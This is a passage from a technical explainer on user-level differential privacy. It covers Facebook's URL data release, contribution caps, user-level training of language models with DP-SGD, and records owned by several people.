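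Facebook added Gaussian noise to the counts. To decide how much, it estimated how many actions of each type a user at the 99th percentile had taken, then set the noise to give that user a chosen guarantee. For views, Karrer and colleagues report a 99th percentile of 51,914 links, or about 55 a day over 31 months, and noise with a standard deviation of 2,228. Each view changes a separate count or adds one to a shared row, and they analyse the case where a user adds at most one to each row. The distance between the results with and without this user is then √51,914, or about 228, so

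ρ = 51,914 / (2 × 2,228²) ≈ 0.0052.

Damien Desfontaines, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, gives the published parameters:

| Actions covered | Share of users | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one type | 99% | 0.0052 | 0.41 |
| All types together | 96.6% | 0.0728 | 1.69 |

The 0.41 comes from a general conversion between ρ and ε, while Karrer and colleagues' exact calculation for views gives 0.349. Meta's *Private environment data tables* lists 11 types of action and three types of user report, 14 in all, and 14 times 0.0052 is 0.0728. The 96.6% are therefore probably the users who stayed within the limit on all 14 types.

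This dataset also shows how pessimistic the general theorem can be. A single view has a ρ of about 10⁻⁷. Multiplying that by the square of 51,914 gives about 271, which is 51,914 times the value Facebook could justify using the table's structure.

### The heaviest 1%

Facebook did not cap the number of actions per user, so the heaviest users have weaker guarantees than the published ones. The exact condition for Gaussian noise gives the following values for views, again assuming each user adds at most one to each row.

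| Links viewed | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.0007 |
| 51,914 (99th percentile) | 0.0052 | 0.35 |
| 519,140 | 0.052 | 1.2 |
| 5,191,400 | 0.52 | 4.5 |
| 38 million (every link) | 3.8 | 15 |

Someone just above the 99th percentile has almost the same protection as someone just below it, and even someone with ten times as many views has an ε that many publishers would accept. These figures cover only views, so a person who is also among the heaviest users for clicks, comments and reactions has a larger combined ε. On a platform with billions of users, the heaviest 1% includes tens of millions of accounts.

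Kifer and colleagues explain why Facebook accepted action-level privacy. Four of the five had advised Facebook on privacy as paid committee members, and Messing worked there. Existing DP software was designed for one row per user, and the data would have been useless in that form. Those tools also couldn't handle the volume, which exceeded a petabyte a day for views alone. They call action-level privacy a "principled compromise", better than withholding important data or using a less rigorous method, but say that organisations should keep working towards user-level DP. Messing (2020), in *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release*, also mentions "preserving more underlying signal in the data".

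That last reason needs qualifying, because Facebook added far more noise than it needed to protect single actions. A standard deviation of about 10 would have been enough to protect one view at ε = 0.349, but the actual noise was 228 times larger. If Facebook had also counted no more than 51,914 views per user, the same noise would have given every user the 0.349 guarantee for views. This limit would have introduced some bias, since the totals would omit part of the heaviest users' activity.

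Whether the weaker protection matters depends on who the heaviest users are. Kifer and colleagues consider weaker protection potentially acceptable when these users are probably automated accounts, but not when they are the people who most need privacy or most interest researchers. The second case seems to fit research on misinformation. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), which used the dataset to study partisan news, warns that a small group of very active users may account for some of the trends it found.

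The loss of accuracy mainly affects small counts. To count the Americans who viewed one link in one month, a researcher has to add 126 rows. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of about 25,000, so a link with 10,000 American views is indistinguishable from one with none. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* left out less popular websites partly for this reason. Its totals for large groups of users and popular sites had signal-to-noise ratios above 100,000, so the noise hardly affected them.

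### What the 99% figure leaves out

A percentile is a statistic about private data, so Kifer and colleagues say a publisher must estimate it with user-level DP. They also warn that the percentile depends on who counts as a user. If a company adds 99 million empty accounts to a dataset of 1 million real users, all the real users can fall above the 99th percentile. The company could then add very little noise and still claim to protect 99% of users.

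Desfontaines points out that Facebook used DP to estimate the percentiles and to select links with enough shares, but did not include either step in the published ε. Kifer and colleagues report that the selection step used Laplace noise with scale 5. If one user can add only one to a link's share count, the selection step has an ε of 0.2 for a single public share, or as much as 20 for someone who shared 100 links. The practical risk is probably small because those shares were already public, but a minor step can still have a much larger ε than the main release.

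Facebook's public announcement, *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact* (Nayak, 2020), did not mention the privacy unit. It said that results are the same "whether or not a given individual is included in the data", which describes user-level DP and, without an ε, sounds like an absolute promise. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* is more accurate, stating that the protection is action-level and also provides "a degree of user-level differential privacy". It also says Meta adds new data twice a year, so a user's number of actions can keep growing after the original calculation.

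### Several guarantees from one release

Every row in the table of views describes the same release with the same noise, and a publisher can state as many such guarantees as it can prove. If the publisher adds Laplace noise with scale 5 to the total for the seven messages to the health-advice chatbot, and the contribution bounds are the same as before, ε is 0.2 for a message, 0.4 for a user-day, 0.6 for a user, 0.8 for a household and 1 for an employer. The publisher does not add these values together, because it has released only one number.

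A publisher can also start with separate limits for records and users. Suppose it wants ε to be at most 0.1 for any record and 2 for any user, and no user has more than 50 records. To meet the user limit, the record-level ε can be at most 2/50, or 0.04. This is stricter than 0.1, so a record-level procedure at ε = 0.04 satisfies both limits.

Ding and colleagues study a harder case, where the limits vary by record and by user. In their example, several banks pool their customers' transactions. A bank may want stronger protection for a large cash deposit than for a coffee purchase, and some customers may need stronger protection because of their occupation. User-level DP automatically covers records when everyone has the same ε, but it may not when the limits vary, because a customer's overall limit can be looser than the limit for one of their deposits.

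Ding and colleagues' definition, hybrid personalised DP, sets a privacy limit for each record and each user. Adding or removing a record r can change the chance of an output by a factor of at most e^Φ_rec(r), where Φ_rec(r) is the limit for that record. Adding or removing any number of user u's records can change it by a factor of at most e^Φ_user(u), where Φ_user(u) is the limit for that user. The simplest way to meet these limits is to run everything at the strictest level that any possible record or user could require. That adds far too much noise for most datasets, so Ding and colleagues delete some records first.

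Suppose a customer has an overall limit of 1 and four transactions, each with its own limit: 0.1 for a deposit, 0.3 for rent, 0.5 for groceries and 0.8 for a coffee. These limits add up to 1.7. Deleting the coffee, which has the loosest limit, brings the sum down to 0.9, within the customer's limit.

This step alone can reveal too much about a single record. If the customer also has a medical bill with a limit of 0.2, the sum without the coffee is 1.1, so the groceries have to be removed too. Adding the bill and removing the groceries can together change the chance of an output by a factor of up to e^0.7, although the bill's limit of 0.2 allows only e^0.2.

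Ding and colleagues therefore choose a threshold τ and delete every record with a limit below it. They lower the limits of all remaining records to τ, then delete more records from any customer whose total is still too high. At τ = 0.3, this removes the deposit and the medical bill and leaves three transactions with a combined limit of 0.9. The remaining records now need equal protection, so an ordinary record-level procedure can process them. A lower τ would keep more records but require more noise, and a separate private step chooses a value that balances the two.

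In tests on counts, sums and maximums, the method reduced error by an average factor of 16.56 compared with the best alternative in each setting. The median was 6.61, so a minority of very large improvements raised the average. The method deletes the records with the strictest limits first, which is a drawback for statistics about sensitive transactions. A bank publishing total cash deposits might find that most of them were missing. The definition also treats the limits as public and assumes that each record belongs to only one user. Ding and colleagues leave jointly owned records to future work.

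## Limiting what each user contributes

Deleting some of a user's records, as Ding and colleagues do, is also the usual way to build user-level DP. The publisher sets one contribution bound, k, for everyone, so the most active user has the same ε as the least active. For a published total, the procedure has four steps:

1. Group the records by user identifier.
2. Keep at most k records for each user and discard the rest.
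3. Calculate the total from the records that remain.
4. Add Laplace noise with scale k/ε.

If the publisher caps each user at two chatbot messages, it drops one of Ana's three, and the total in the earlier table falls from seven to six. Removing any one user can now change the total by at most 2, so at ε = 1 the standard deviation of the noise falls from 4.2 to 2.8.

Records with amounts need a second limit, on the size of each amount. If a shop counts at most five purchases per customer, and at most £100 of each purchase, its sales total has a sensitivity of £500.

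The publisher can keep up to k records per user, chosen at random or by a rule such as taking the longest, but the choice must depend only on that user's own data. Otherwise one person's records could affect which records are kept for other people, and the sensitivity could exceed k. The publisher can't choose separately for each user when a record has several owners, the case that Ganesh and colleagues study. If the publisher uses the data to choose k, that step must also be differentially private, as Facebook's percentiles were, and its ε counts towards the total.

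### Choosing the cap

As in the café example, a low cap discards data and a high cap requires more noise. Suppose 990 people contribute one record each and 10 contribute 100 each, so the true total is 1,990. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise and the typical (root-mean-square) error, which combines the noise with the undercount.

| Cap | Undercount | Noise at ε = 1 | Typical error at ε = 1 | Noise at ε = 0.1 | Typical error at ε = 0.1 |
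|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1.4 | 990 | 14 | 990 |
| 33 | 670 | 47 | 672 | 467 | 817 |
| 100 | 0 | 141 | 141 | 1,414 | 1,414 |

At ε = 1, the publisher should count every record. At ε = 0.1, the noise for a cap of 100 is nearly as large as the total. Even a cap of 1 gives a smaller error, and a cap of 33 gives a smaller one still. The publisher cannot simply add the missing records back afterwards, because the size of the undercount is private information about the heavy users.

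The best cap depends on ε. Raising the cap by one recovers one record from every user still above it but adds 1/ε to the average size of the noise, so it is worthwhile only if more than 1/ε users are above the cap. At ε = 1, ten heavy users are easily enough. At ε = 0.1, the records recovered from them exactly equal the added noise, so the undercount plus the average noise comes to 1,000 for every cap from 1 to 100. The best cap in the table is 33 because root-mean-square error gives extra weight to large errors.

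*Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2025) derives a similar rule for averages of values between 0 and a known maximum U. The method can keep all the records and restrict their values instead. It first calculates the largest total each user could have, which is U times the user's number of records. The threshold T is the ⌈2/ε⌉-th largest of these totals, where ⌈2/ε⌉ is 2/ε rounded up. For any user whose largest possible total exceeds T, the method moves the values into a band around U/2 that is narrow enough that the user's total can vary by at most T.

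Suppose the values are scores from 0 to 10 and T is 200. The method doesn't change the scores of a user who has 20 of them. A user with 100 scores could otherwise change the total by 1,000, so the method raises that user's scores below 4 to 4 and lowers those above 6 to 6. The rule contains a 2 because the band narrows from both ends, so making it two points narrower moves a score by at most one.

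At ε = 1, the threshold comes from the second-largest user, and at ε = 0.1 from the twentieth-largest. If there are fewer than 2/ε users, T is zero and the method publishes U/2 regardless of the data. Rameshwar and Tandon proved that their rule gives the smallest worst-case error of any method that drops records or restricts their values in this way. They describe a widely used 2019 method by Amin and colleagues that also sets its threshold by the ⌈2/ε⌉-th largest value, which it estimates privately. In simulations with independent records, the newer method had much smaller average errors for selected dataset sizes. But it treats each user's number of records as public, so it does not suit a publisher who needs to hide how active someone is.

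### Sampling records or sampling users

Training a model involves thousands of noisy steps, and the publisher can limit each user's influence either before training or at every step. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) compare a method of each kind in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*.

DP-SGD-ELS (example-level sampling) caps the dataset once, before training, and then runs ordinary DP-SGD on batches that include each remaining record with probability p. The update to the model is

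(1/B) · [sum of clipped record gradients + noise],

where B is the expected number of records in the batch.

DP-SGD-ULS (user-level sampling) selects users instead. For each selected user, the software takes up to G records, averages their gradients and clips the average to length C. The update is

(1/M) · [sum of clipped user averages + noise],

where M is the expected number of users in the batch. In both methods, the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.

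Under ULS, adding or removing a user changes the sum by at most C, however many records go into the average, so G does not affect the privacy calculation. The software can draw different records each time it selects the same user, so a long training run may use most of a heavy user's data, whereas ELS permanently discards all records above the cap. ULS comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while each keeps its own raw data.

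For ELS, the publisher has to convert a record-level guarantee into a user-level one. The group privacy theorem gives a very loose answer because it ignores how DP-SGD samples records. With a cap of 10 and p = 1%, a batch contains none of a given user's records 90.4% of the time, one of them 9.1% of the time, and two or more only 0.4% of the time. Charles and colleagues proved that the tightest possible guarantee comes from comparing two distributions over all the training steps:

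N(0, σ²) and N(X, σ²), where X ~ Binomial(k, p).

Here X is the number of the user's records in a batch. In their examples with 2,000 steps, ε rose almost in proportion to the cap, whereas under the generic conversion it rose exponentially. In a Google Research article about the work, *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, Ganesh and Charles (2025) write that earlier methods added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary.

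Under ELS, the cap can sometimes be raised without adding noise. Suppose 1,000 users have at least 20 records each, and the average batch has 100 records. With a cap of 1, the software samples from 1,000 records and selects each with probability 10%. With a cap of 20, it samples from 20,000 records and selects each with probability 0.5%. Either way, each user contributes an average of 0.1 records to a batch. Ponomareva and colleagues note that raising the cap therefore has little effect on ε if the batch size and number of steps are fixed.

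The calculation changes when some users contribute far more than others. In the earlier example of 990 light users and 10 heavy users, a cap of 20 leaves only 1,190 records. A heavy user then has about 1.7 records in the average batch, 17 times as many as with a cap of 1, and the noise has to be large enough to protect that user.

Whether ELS or ULS adds less noise depends on how much each user's records differ. Suppose the publisher can compute 1,024 gradients per step. ELS uses 1,024 records, mostly from different people if there are many users. ULS with G = 16 uses 16 records from each of 64 users. If a user's 16 gradients are identical, their average is as long as each of them, and ULS gains nothing from averaging. If they are the same length and at right angles to one another, their average is only a quarter as long. The publisher can then divide C by four, which also divides the noise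 by four.

Charles and colleagues calculated the noise in many such cases. ELS had less noise in nearly all of them when each user's gradients were identical. ULS often had less when each user's gradients were at right angles to each other, especially at small ε or with a large computing budget. They also simulated 256 users with 16 records each and estimated the population average. ULS with one record per selected user was at least about as accurate as ELS in every setting. Using more records per user helped most when a user's records varied widely, ε was small or the computing budget was large.

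### When more records per user reduce the error

Having more records from each user can improve accuracy by more than the extra protection reduces it. Suppose 1,000 people score their sleep from 0 to 100 every night, and an app publishes the average of their personal averages. Replacing one person could change the result by up to 0.1. If the app knew that nearly everyone's average fell within a particular 20-point band, it could clip the averages to that band. This would reduce the sensitivity from 0.1 to 0.02, so the app would need only a fifth of the noise.

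The standard deviation of these personal averages is

√(b² + w²/m),

where b is the standard deviation of people's long-run averages, w is the standard deviation of one person's nightly scores, and m is the number of nights. If everyone has the same long-run average (b = 0) and w = 20, the averages have a standard deviation of 20 after one night but only 2 after 100. A 20-point band would then cover almost everyone. If b = 15, the figure falls only from 25 to 15.1, and a narrow band would remove real differences between people.

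Much of the theory of user-level DP makes the favourable assumption that every record comes from the same distribution. Users' averages then get closer together as each user contributes more records, so algorithms can privately find the narrow range containing these averages and add less noise. Similarity among one person's records does not have the same effect. If all of Ana's records are near-copies of each other, 100 of them reveal little more about the population than one does.

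In 2024, Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu designed an algorithm of this type for model training. At each step, it checks whether most users' average gradients are within a distance τ of each other. If so, it removes the outliers and adds noise proportional to τ instead of C; otherwise, it stops. When all records come from the same distribution, the algorithm achieves the best possible trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

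Chua and colleagues checked whether real text meets this condition, using emails and book summaries with up to 50 records per user or book. The algorithm would add less noise than ULS in most of their settings only if τ were less than a tenth of C. In the data, τ was about equal to C. People write about different things in different ways, so their gradients point in different directions, and the algorithm would almost never have reached its low-noise step.

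Other theoretical work covers users with only a few records each. Charles and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Ghazi and colleagues that can convert any example-level DP algorithm into a user-level one. It searches for a subset of the data on which the algorithm's output stays stable when some records are deleted, then runs the algorithm on that subset. In the worst case, the search time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of records, so the method is impractical for language models.

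### Language-model experiments in 2024

Two teams, both mostly at Google, tested ELS and ULS on language models in 2024. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on Enron emails from about 18,000 senders and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries. BookSum does not list authors, so they used each book as the privacy unit. The 9,600 training records in BookSum average 52 per book, which implies only about 184 books.

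The table gives the best results for each method as perplexity, a measure of prediction error equal to e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 30 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely next tokens.

| ε | Enron, ELS | Enron, ULS | BookSum, ELS | BookSum, ULS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
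| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |

ULS was slightly better in seven of the eight comparisons, but the largest difference was only 0.2. Adding DP had a far larger effect. On Enron, with ten records per sender, ULS reached a perplexity of 18.64 without DP, and user-level DP raised this by about 50% at ε = 8 and 80% at ε = 1. On BookSum, ULS reached 24.12 without DP. With DP, the results hardly changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 8, which suggests that the model learned little from so few books at any of these settings.

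These figures compare user-level DP with no DP, so they do not show how much accuracy a publisher would lose by switching from example-level to user-level DP.

Chua and colleagues also varied the cap. The next table gives their ELS results on Enron, with records chosen at random and the other settings tuned less.

| Cap | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.67 | 32.01 | 30.13 | 23.00 |
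| 5 | 34.26 | 30.92 | 28.74 | 19.88 |
| 10 | 35.23 | 31.45 | 28.51 | 19.53 |

The best cap was 5 at ε = 1 and ε = 3, and 10 at ε = 8. As in the example with 1,000 people, a larger ε justified a higher cap. For ELS with a cap of 10, keeping each sender's longest emails instead of a random selection reduced perplexity by up to 0.3. For ULS, the best method was to join all of a user's records and take a random stretch of text each time.

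Charles and colleagues used much more data and a larger model, with 350 million parameters. They first removed pretraining text that overlapped with the fine-tuning data, so that they would not credit fine-tuning with what the model had learned in pretraining.

| | Stack Overflow | CC-News |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a user | Account | Web domain |
| Training examples | 135.8 million | 661,600 |
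| Users | 342,477 | 7,417 |
| Median examples per user | 183 | 16 |
| Most examples from one user | 194,200 | 24,400 |

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ULS had a loss at least as low as ELS in every setting. On CC-News, it did better in many settings. Its advantage tended to be largest when ε was small or more computing was available. Ganesh and Charles later wrote that ELS could be better on CC-News when more privacy was needed. This conflicts with the original paper, although both accounts report that ULS benefits from more computing. ULS and ELS both had a lower loss than the pretrained model in every setting, so fine-tuning was worthwhile even with user-level DP.

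CC-News had only 7,417 domains, so the researchers calculated ε as if there were ten times as many. The real domains therefore did not receive the stated protection. In another test at ε = 4, they varied the assumed number of users from 7,417 to 741,700. ELS benefited more from additional users, and ULS more from additional computing.

For ELS, Charles and colleagues recommend setting the cap at the median number of records per user, which the publisher can estimate with a private algorithm. Caps of about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on CC-News worked well across different values of ε and computing budgets. This may be because at least half of all users supply another record each time the cap rises by one, until it reaches the median. The dataset therefore keeps growing, and the heaviest users' share of each batch rises only slowly.

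The rule does not fit Chua and colleagues' results. The median Enron sender had two records, yet a cap of 2 performed worst of the three caps at every ε. Their software repeated records for senders who had fewer than the cap, which may have affected the comparison. Even so, when the median is this low, a publisher should probably also test a few higher caps, on public data if possible.

With ULS, the publisher divides a fixed amount of computation between including more users in each batch and taking more records from each user. On Stack Overflow at ε = 4, it was better to increase the batch to 512 users before taking more than one record from each. Earlier federated-learning experiments on the same dataset used 1,000 users with 256 records each. Charles and colleagues achieved a lower loss with about the same amount of computation by using 4,096 users with 64 records each.

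They also give a way to choose these numbers without many trial runs. The publisher starts with a small batch and estimates whether doubling the users or doubling the records per user would reduce the noise more. The publisher then makes the better change and repeats the process until the budget is used up. Doubling the users lowers the noise multiplier, while doubling the records per user shortens the average gradients by an amount the publisher measures on a sample of users.

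All these models are much smaller than those now in wide use. Chua and colleagues found a similar relationship between ε and the best cap in larger versions of GPT-2, but Charles and colleagues leave open how either method performs as models grow.

### The same task with both units

In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) used both record-level and user-level DP for the same task, summarising the main themes in a large set of customer reviews. The data were Amazon reviews of beauty products and Yelp reviews of restaurants.

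The system, DP-SPIN, starts with a list of themes, such as "long wait times", taken from separate data. It gives each review weights on up to three themes that total at most 1. For record-level DP, it adds up the weights of all reviews. For user-level DP, it first adds up each reviewer's weights and scales them down if they total more than 1. If someone wrote 20 reviews, each may then count for a twentieth as much, but none is discarded. The system adds noise to the theme totals and selects the ten largest. A language model then writes a summary from those ten themes alone.

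With these limits, adding or removing one reviewer changes the totals by at most 1, the same as adding or removing one review, so user-level and record-level DP need the same noise at a given ε. The signal is weaker under user-level DP because a thousand reviews by 100 people have a combined weight of at most 100, compared with up to 1,000 under record-level DP.

At user level, the themes that DP-SPIN selected had nearly as much total weight as the true top ten at every ε that Razeghi tested. An alternative version selects the themes privately one at a time and then adds noise only to their totals, and it did worse at small ε. The results suggest that user-level DP can work with little loss of accuracy when the output is a short list of common themes, which is much simpler than a language model's millions of parameters.

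However, Razeghi compared the selected themes with totals that already included the scaling. The high scores show that noise did little damage, but they don't show how much the scaling changed the ranking of themes. If a few prolific reviewers wrote most of the complaints about waiting times, scaling could push that theme out of the top ten before the system added any noise, and the score would not reflect the loss.

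### Software, data pipelines and heavy contributors

ELS is easier to adopt than ULS. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, most established libraries for DP training, including Opacus, TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy, support only example-level DP. A publisher can still use them for ELS by first capping the number of records per user and then changing the privacy calculation. Charles and colleagues provide a short program for that calculation. For ULS, the publisher must carry user identifiers through the whole data pipeline, build batches from users, and clip each user's average gradient instead of each record's. As of July 2026, none of the well-known libraries offered ULS, although some teams had built it by combining TensorFlow Privacy with federated learning software.

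For a small team, ELS is a reasonable first choice, since ULS improved perplexity by no more than 0.2 in Chua and colleagues' tests. ULS becomes more attractive with a large computing budget or a strict ε. Chua and colleagues also found it less sensitive to the clipping limit, which could reduce the tuning needed.

The usual privacy calculations for both methods assume that the software selects each record or user independently at every step. Most software instead shuffles the data and works through it in fixed-size batches, as Charles and colleagues did in their experiments. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the true ε can then be up to four times the calculated one. Charles and colleagues consider this mismatch acceptable for comparing algorithms, but not for stating a guarantee about sensitive data. Opacus was the only library Ponomareva and colleagues knew of that implemented independent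 sampling.

Limiting each user's contribution is harder in systems with several private stages. Razeghi gives the example of URANIA, which sorts chatbot conversations into clusters, counts the keywords in each cluster, and writes descriptions from the counts. Its guarantee covers one conversation. Someone with many conversations can influence both the clusters and the keyword counts in several of them, so a user-level version would have to limit that person's effect on every stage. A publisher also needs an identifier to group records by user. Razeghi could test complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau only at record level, because the prepared data had no stable identifier for the people who complained.

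A cap can discard much of the data. At the median cap, ELS drops more than half of the Stack Overflow examples and more than four-fifths of those in CC-News. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that users with more records may also have better ones, so keeping only one record from each user could lower data quality.

Capping also changes whom the results describe. In the example with 1,000 people, the ten heavy users supply about half of all records, but only 1% after a cap of one record per user. Suppose 80% of their messages and 20% of everyone else's are about medication. Medication then accounts for 50% of messages in the full data and about 21% in the capped data. The capped figure is a good estimate of how often the average user asks about medication, but it understates medication's share of the service's workload. ULS has a similar effect on a model, because a selected user's average gradient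 counts once whether the user has ten records or ten thousand.

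## Records that concern several people

User-level DP usually assumes that each record belongs to one user, but an email, group chat or photograph can contain private information about several people. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of an email in which Alice wishes Bob a good recovery from surgery. If the publisher assigns each email to its sender, this one counts as Alice's, and Bob's guarantee covers only the emails he wrote. If ten friends send similar messages, Bob's surgery appears in ten users' data, and none of those emails counts towards the cap on Bob's records.

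An alternative, the multi-attribution model, treats each user as a point and each record as a link that joins everyone the record concerns. A link can join more than two points, so the structure is a hypergraph. In an example adapted from the paper that proposes the model, four people exchange five emails.

| Email | Sender | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | A | B and C |
| 3 | B | D |
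| 4 | C | B |
| 5 | D | C |

If emails belong to their senders, B owns only email 3. In the multi-attribution model, B is an owner of emails 1 to 4.

The publisher still has to decide who counts as an owner. For emails, the publisher can use the address lines, which list the sender and every recipient, but these may omit someone whose words appear only in a quotation. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), which used example-level DP on the Enron emails, notes that these emails are hard to divide by user because one email can have several recipients and can quote other senders. For photographs, software would first have to recognise the faces, and Ganesh and colleagues suggest that a publisher in this position might fall back on single ownership.

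### Three guarantees

The model allows three definitions of neighbouring datasets, which protect different amounts of B's data.

| Guarantee | What can differ between neighbours | What it hides about B |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-data DP | The content of one record | The text of any one email |
| Fixed-graph DP | The content of every record linked to one user | The text of emails 1 to 4 |
| Node DP | The presence of one user and every record linked to that user | The text of emails 1 to 4, and the fact that B exchanged them with A, C and D |

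Edge-data DP is ordinary example-level DP. To define fixed-graph DP and node DP, let xᵢ be the content of record i and eᵢ the set of its owners. Two datasets are fixed-graph neighbours if they have the same owner sets and, for some user u, xᵢ = xᵢ′ whenever u ∉ eᵢ. They are node neighbours if removing all of one user's records from one dataset gives the other.

Ganesh and colleagues chose fixed-graph DP partly because it already gives a substantial guarantee. A publisher could tell Alice that the model would be almost the same if every email she ever sent or received had contained completely different text. Node DP also looked impractical. Existing node-DP algorithms solve an optimisation problem with one variable per link just to count the links in a hypergraph, and model training would require a similar calculation for every parameter at every step.

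Fixed-graph DP does not hide who is linked to whom. Bobocea and Smith (2026), in *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent*, describe a messaging platform that trains a model to predict which users are likely to talk to each other. An attacker could query the model on many pairs and infer that the highest-scoring ones are real contacts. This could work even if every message contained the same public text.

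The risk is less clear for a model trained only on the contents of messages. Ganesh and colleagues' method selects records using only the links, then trains only on the records' contents. It can therefore violate node DP only if the links and the contents are related, and the counterexamples the researchers know of are "extremely brittle". They consider practical attacks on realistic data quite unlikely but leave the question open.

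### Choosing which records to keep

To train with fixed-graph DP, the publisher selects records so that no user owns more than k of them. If k is two, emails 1, 4 and 5 are a valid selection because B and C own two each and A and D own one each. The publisher can then run DP-SGD-ELS, which caps the dataset once before training, with enough noise to protect any two records. DP-SGD-ULS, which averages each user's gradients, can't be applied directly because email 1 would enter the averages of both A and B, so changing B's emails would also change other users' averages.

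No valid selection in this example has four emails. Each of the four people can own at most two selected emails, so the selected emails can have at most eight owners in total, counting repeats. Every email has at least two owners, so a selection of four would have to consist of the four emails with exactly two owners each. B owns three of those, which exceeds the cap.

When each record has only one owner, finding the largest selection is trivial, because the publisher can keep up to k records for each user separately. If a record has several owners, keeping it counts towards the limit of k for each of them. Ganesh and colleagues proved that finding the largest selection is then NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every dataset.

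Their proof starts from a classic hard problem: given a set of dots, some of them joined by lines, the task is to find the largest group in which no two dots are joined. Each dot becomes a record, and each line becomes a user who owns the two records at its ends. With a cap of one record per user, the publisher can keep two records only if they have no owner in common, so the largest selection is the largest group of unjoined dots. The problem remains hard even when no record has more than three owners.

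Ganesh and colleagues therefore use a greedy method. It sorts the records by number of owners, fewest first. It then goes through the list once, keeping each record unless one of its owners has already reached the cap. In the example, with a cap of two, it keeps emails 1 and 3, skips email 4 because B has reached the cap, keeps email 5 and skips email 2.

The result can depend on how the method orders records with equal numbers of owners. With a cap of one email per person, a method that starts with email 1 can still keep email 5. If it starts with email 4, B and C both reach the cap, so it can't keep any other email.

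The greedy method handles records one at a time, which is slow for very large datasets. Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, propose a version that many computers can run at once. It works in rounds:

1. For each user below the cap, the software proposes that user's highest-ranked remaining records, up to the number of places the user has left.
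2. A record enters the selection only if the software has proposed it for all of its owners in the same round.
3. The software drops the remaining records of every user who has reached the cap.

By default, all users share one random ranking of the emails. Suppose the cap is two and the ranking is 4, 1, 2, 5, 3. In the first round, the software proposes emails 1 and 2 for A, 4 and 1 for B, 4 and 2 for C, and 5 and 3 for D. It selects emails 1 and 4 because it proposed them for all their owners. B has now reached the cap, so the software drops B's other emails, 2 and 3. In the second round, it proposes email 5 for both C and D and selects it, so the final selection is emails 1, 4 and 5.

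The shared ranking guarantees progress because the highest-ranked remaining record is at the top of each of its owners' lists. Cohen-Addad and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how close their method comes to the largest possible selection. The method probably favours records with few owners, since those need fewer proposals in the same round.

### Tests on research papers

Ganesh and colleagues tested the greedy method on 1.9 million abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and treated each paper's authors as its owners. They compared the method's selections with the largest possible ones, which they found using optimisation software that did not finish for caps above three.

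| Cap | Greedy selection | Largest possible selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370,019 | 374,663 |
| 3 | 475,831 | 482,128 |

The greedy method selected nearly 99% as many abstracts as the optimal method. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT-Tiny, a small language model, to fill in missing words. Training on the greedy selection needed at most 1.25% more noise than training on the optimal one, and the model's loss was at most 0.25% higher. The cap affected the amount of data much more than the choice of method did. Even the largest selection kept only about a fifth of the abstracts at a cap of two and a quarter at a cap of three.

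The greedy method's preference for papers with few authors did more harm. To measure this harm, the researchers trained another model with the same noise on a random selection of the same size. This selection ignored the cap, so the model did not have the same guarantee, but the comparison isolated the effect of paper choice. The greedy selection gave noticeably worse results, as if ε had been smaller by a factor of √2 or more. Abstracts with more authors than the median were at least as useful for training as a random selection. For email, the greedy method would keep one-to-one messages ahead of group threads, which could be a serious drawback for a publisher who wants to study group discussions.

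Correcting the bias did not help on this dataset. The researchers tried alternating between papers with few and many authors, which gave a more balanced but smaller selection. At every ε they tested, the largest selection worked best because it needed the least noise. Some rebalancing did improve accuracy for a simpler model on artificial data.

Repeating abstracts worked better. Each copy counted towards the authors' caps, so the guarantee stayed the same. At a cap of three, repeats raised the greedy selection from 475,831 to 651,409 examples, and models trained with repeats had a lower loss at every cap and ε tested. Optimisation software found a selection of 692,943 examples, but this selection repeated single-author papers so often that only 231,429 examples were distinct, and the model trained on it was worse.

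These experiments used values of ε from 4 to 64, so the results may not apply to stricter guarantees. The researchers also calculated the noise as if they had used larger batches than they did. Their results estimate what a publisher with more computing power could achieve.

### Hiding who is linked to whom

The greedy method does not satisfy node DP, because adding one person can change which records it keeps for everyone else. Aden-Ali, Sealfon and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Node Differential Privacy via Node-Stable Graph Projections* with a chain of people, each of whom has emailed the next. Suppose the cap is one record per person. Working from the left, the greedy method keeps the emails between persons 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on. If a new person 0 emails person 1, it keeps those between 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on instead. Adding one person has changed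 every selected record, but the noise is only enough to hide a change in one.

Aden-Ali and colleagues prevent this by giving each person a random cap between the intended cap and a slightly higher limit. If a newcomer takes one of person 1's places, the effect is much the same as if person 1 had drawn a slightly different cap, so the rest of the chain changes little. This method requires more noise, because the publisher has to protect as many records as the higher limit allows. The gap between the two limits is roughly log(1/δ)/ε², or about 14 records at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants.

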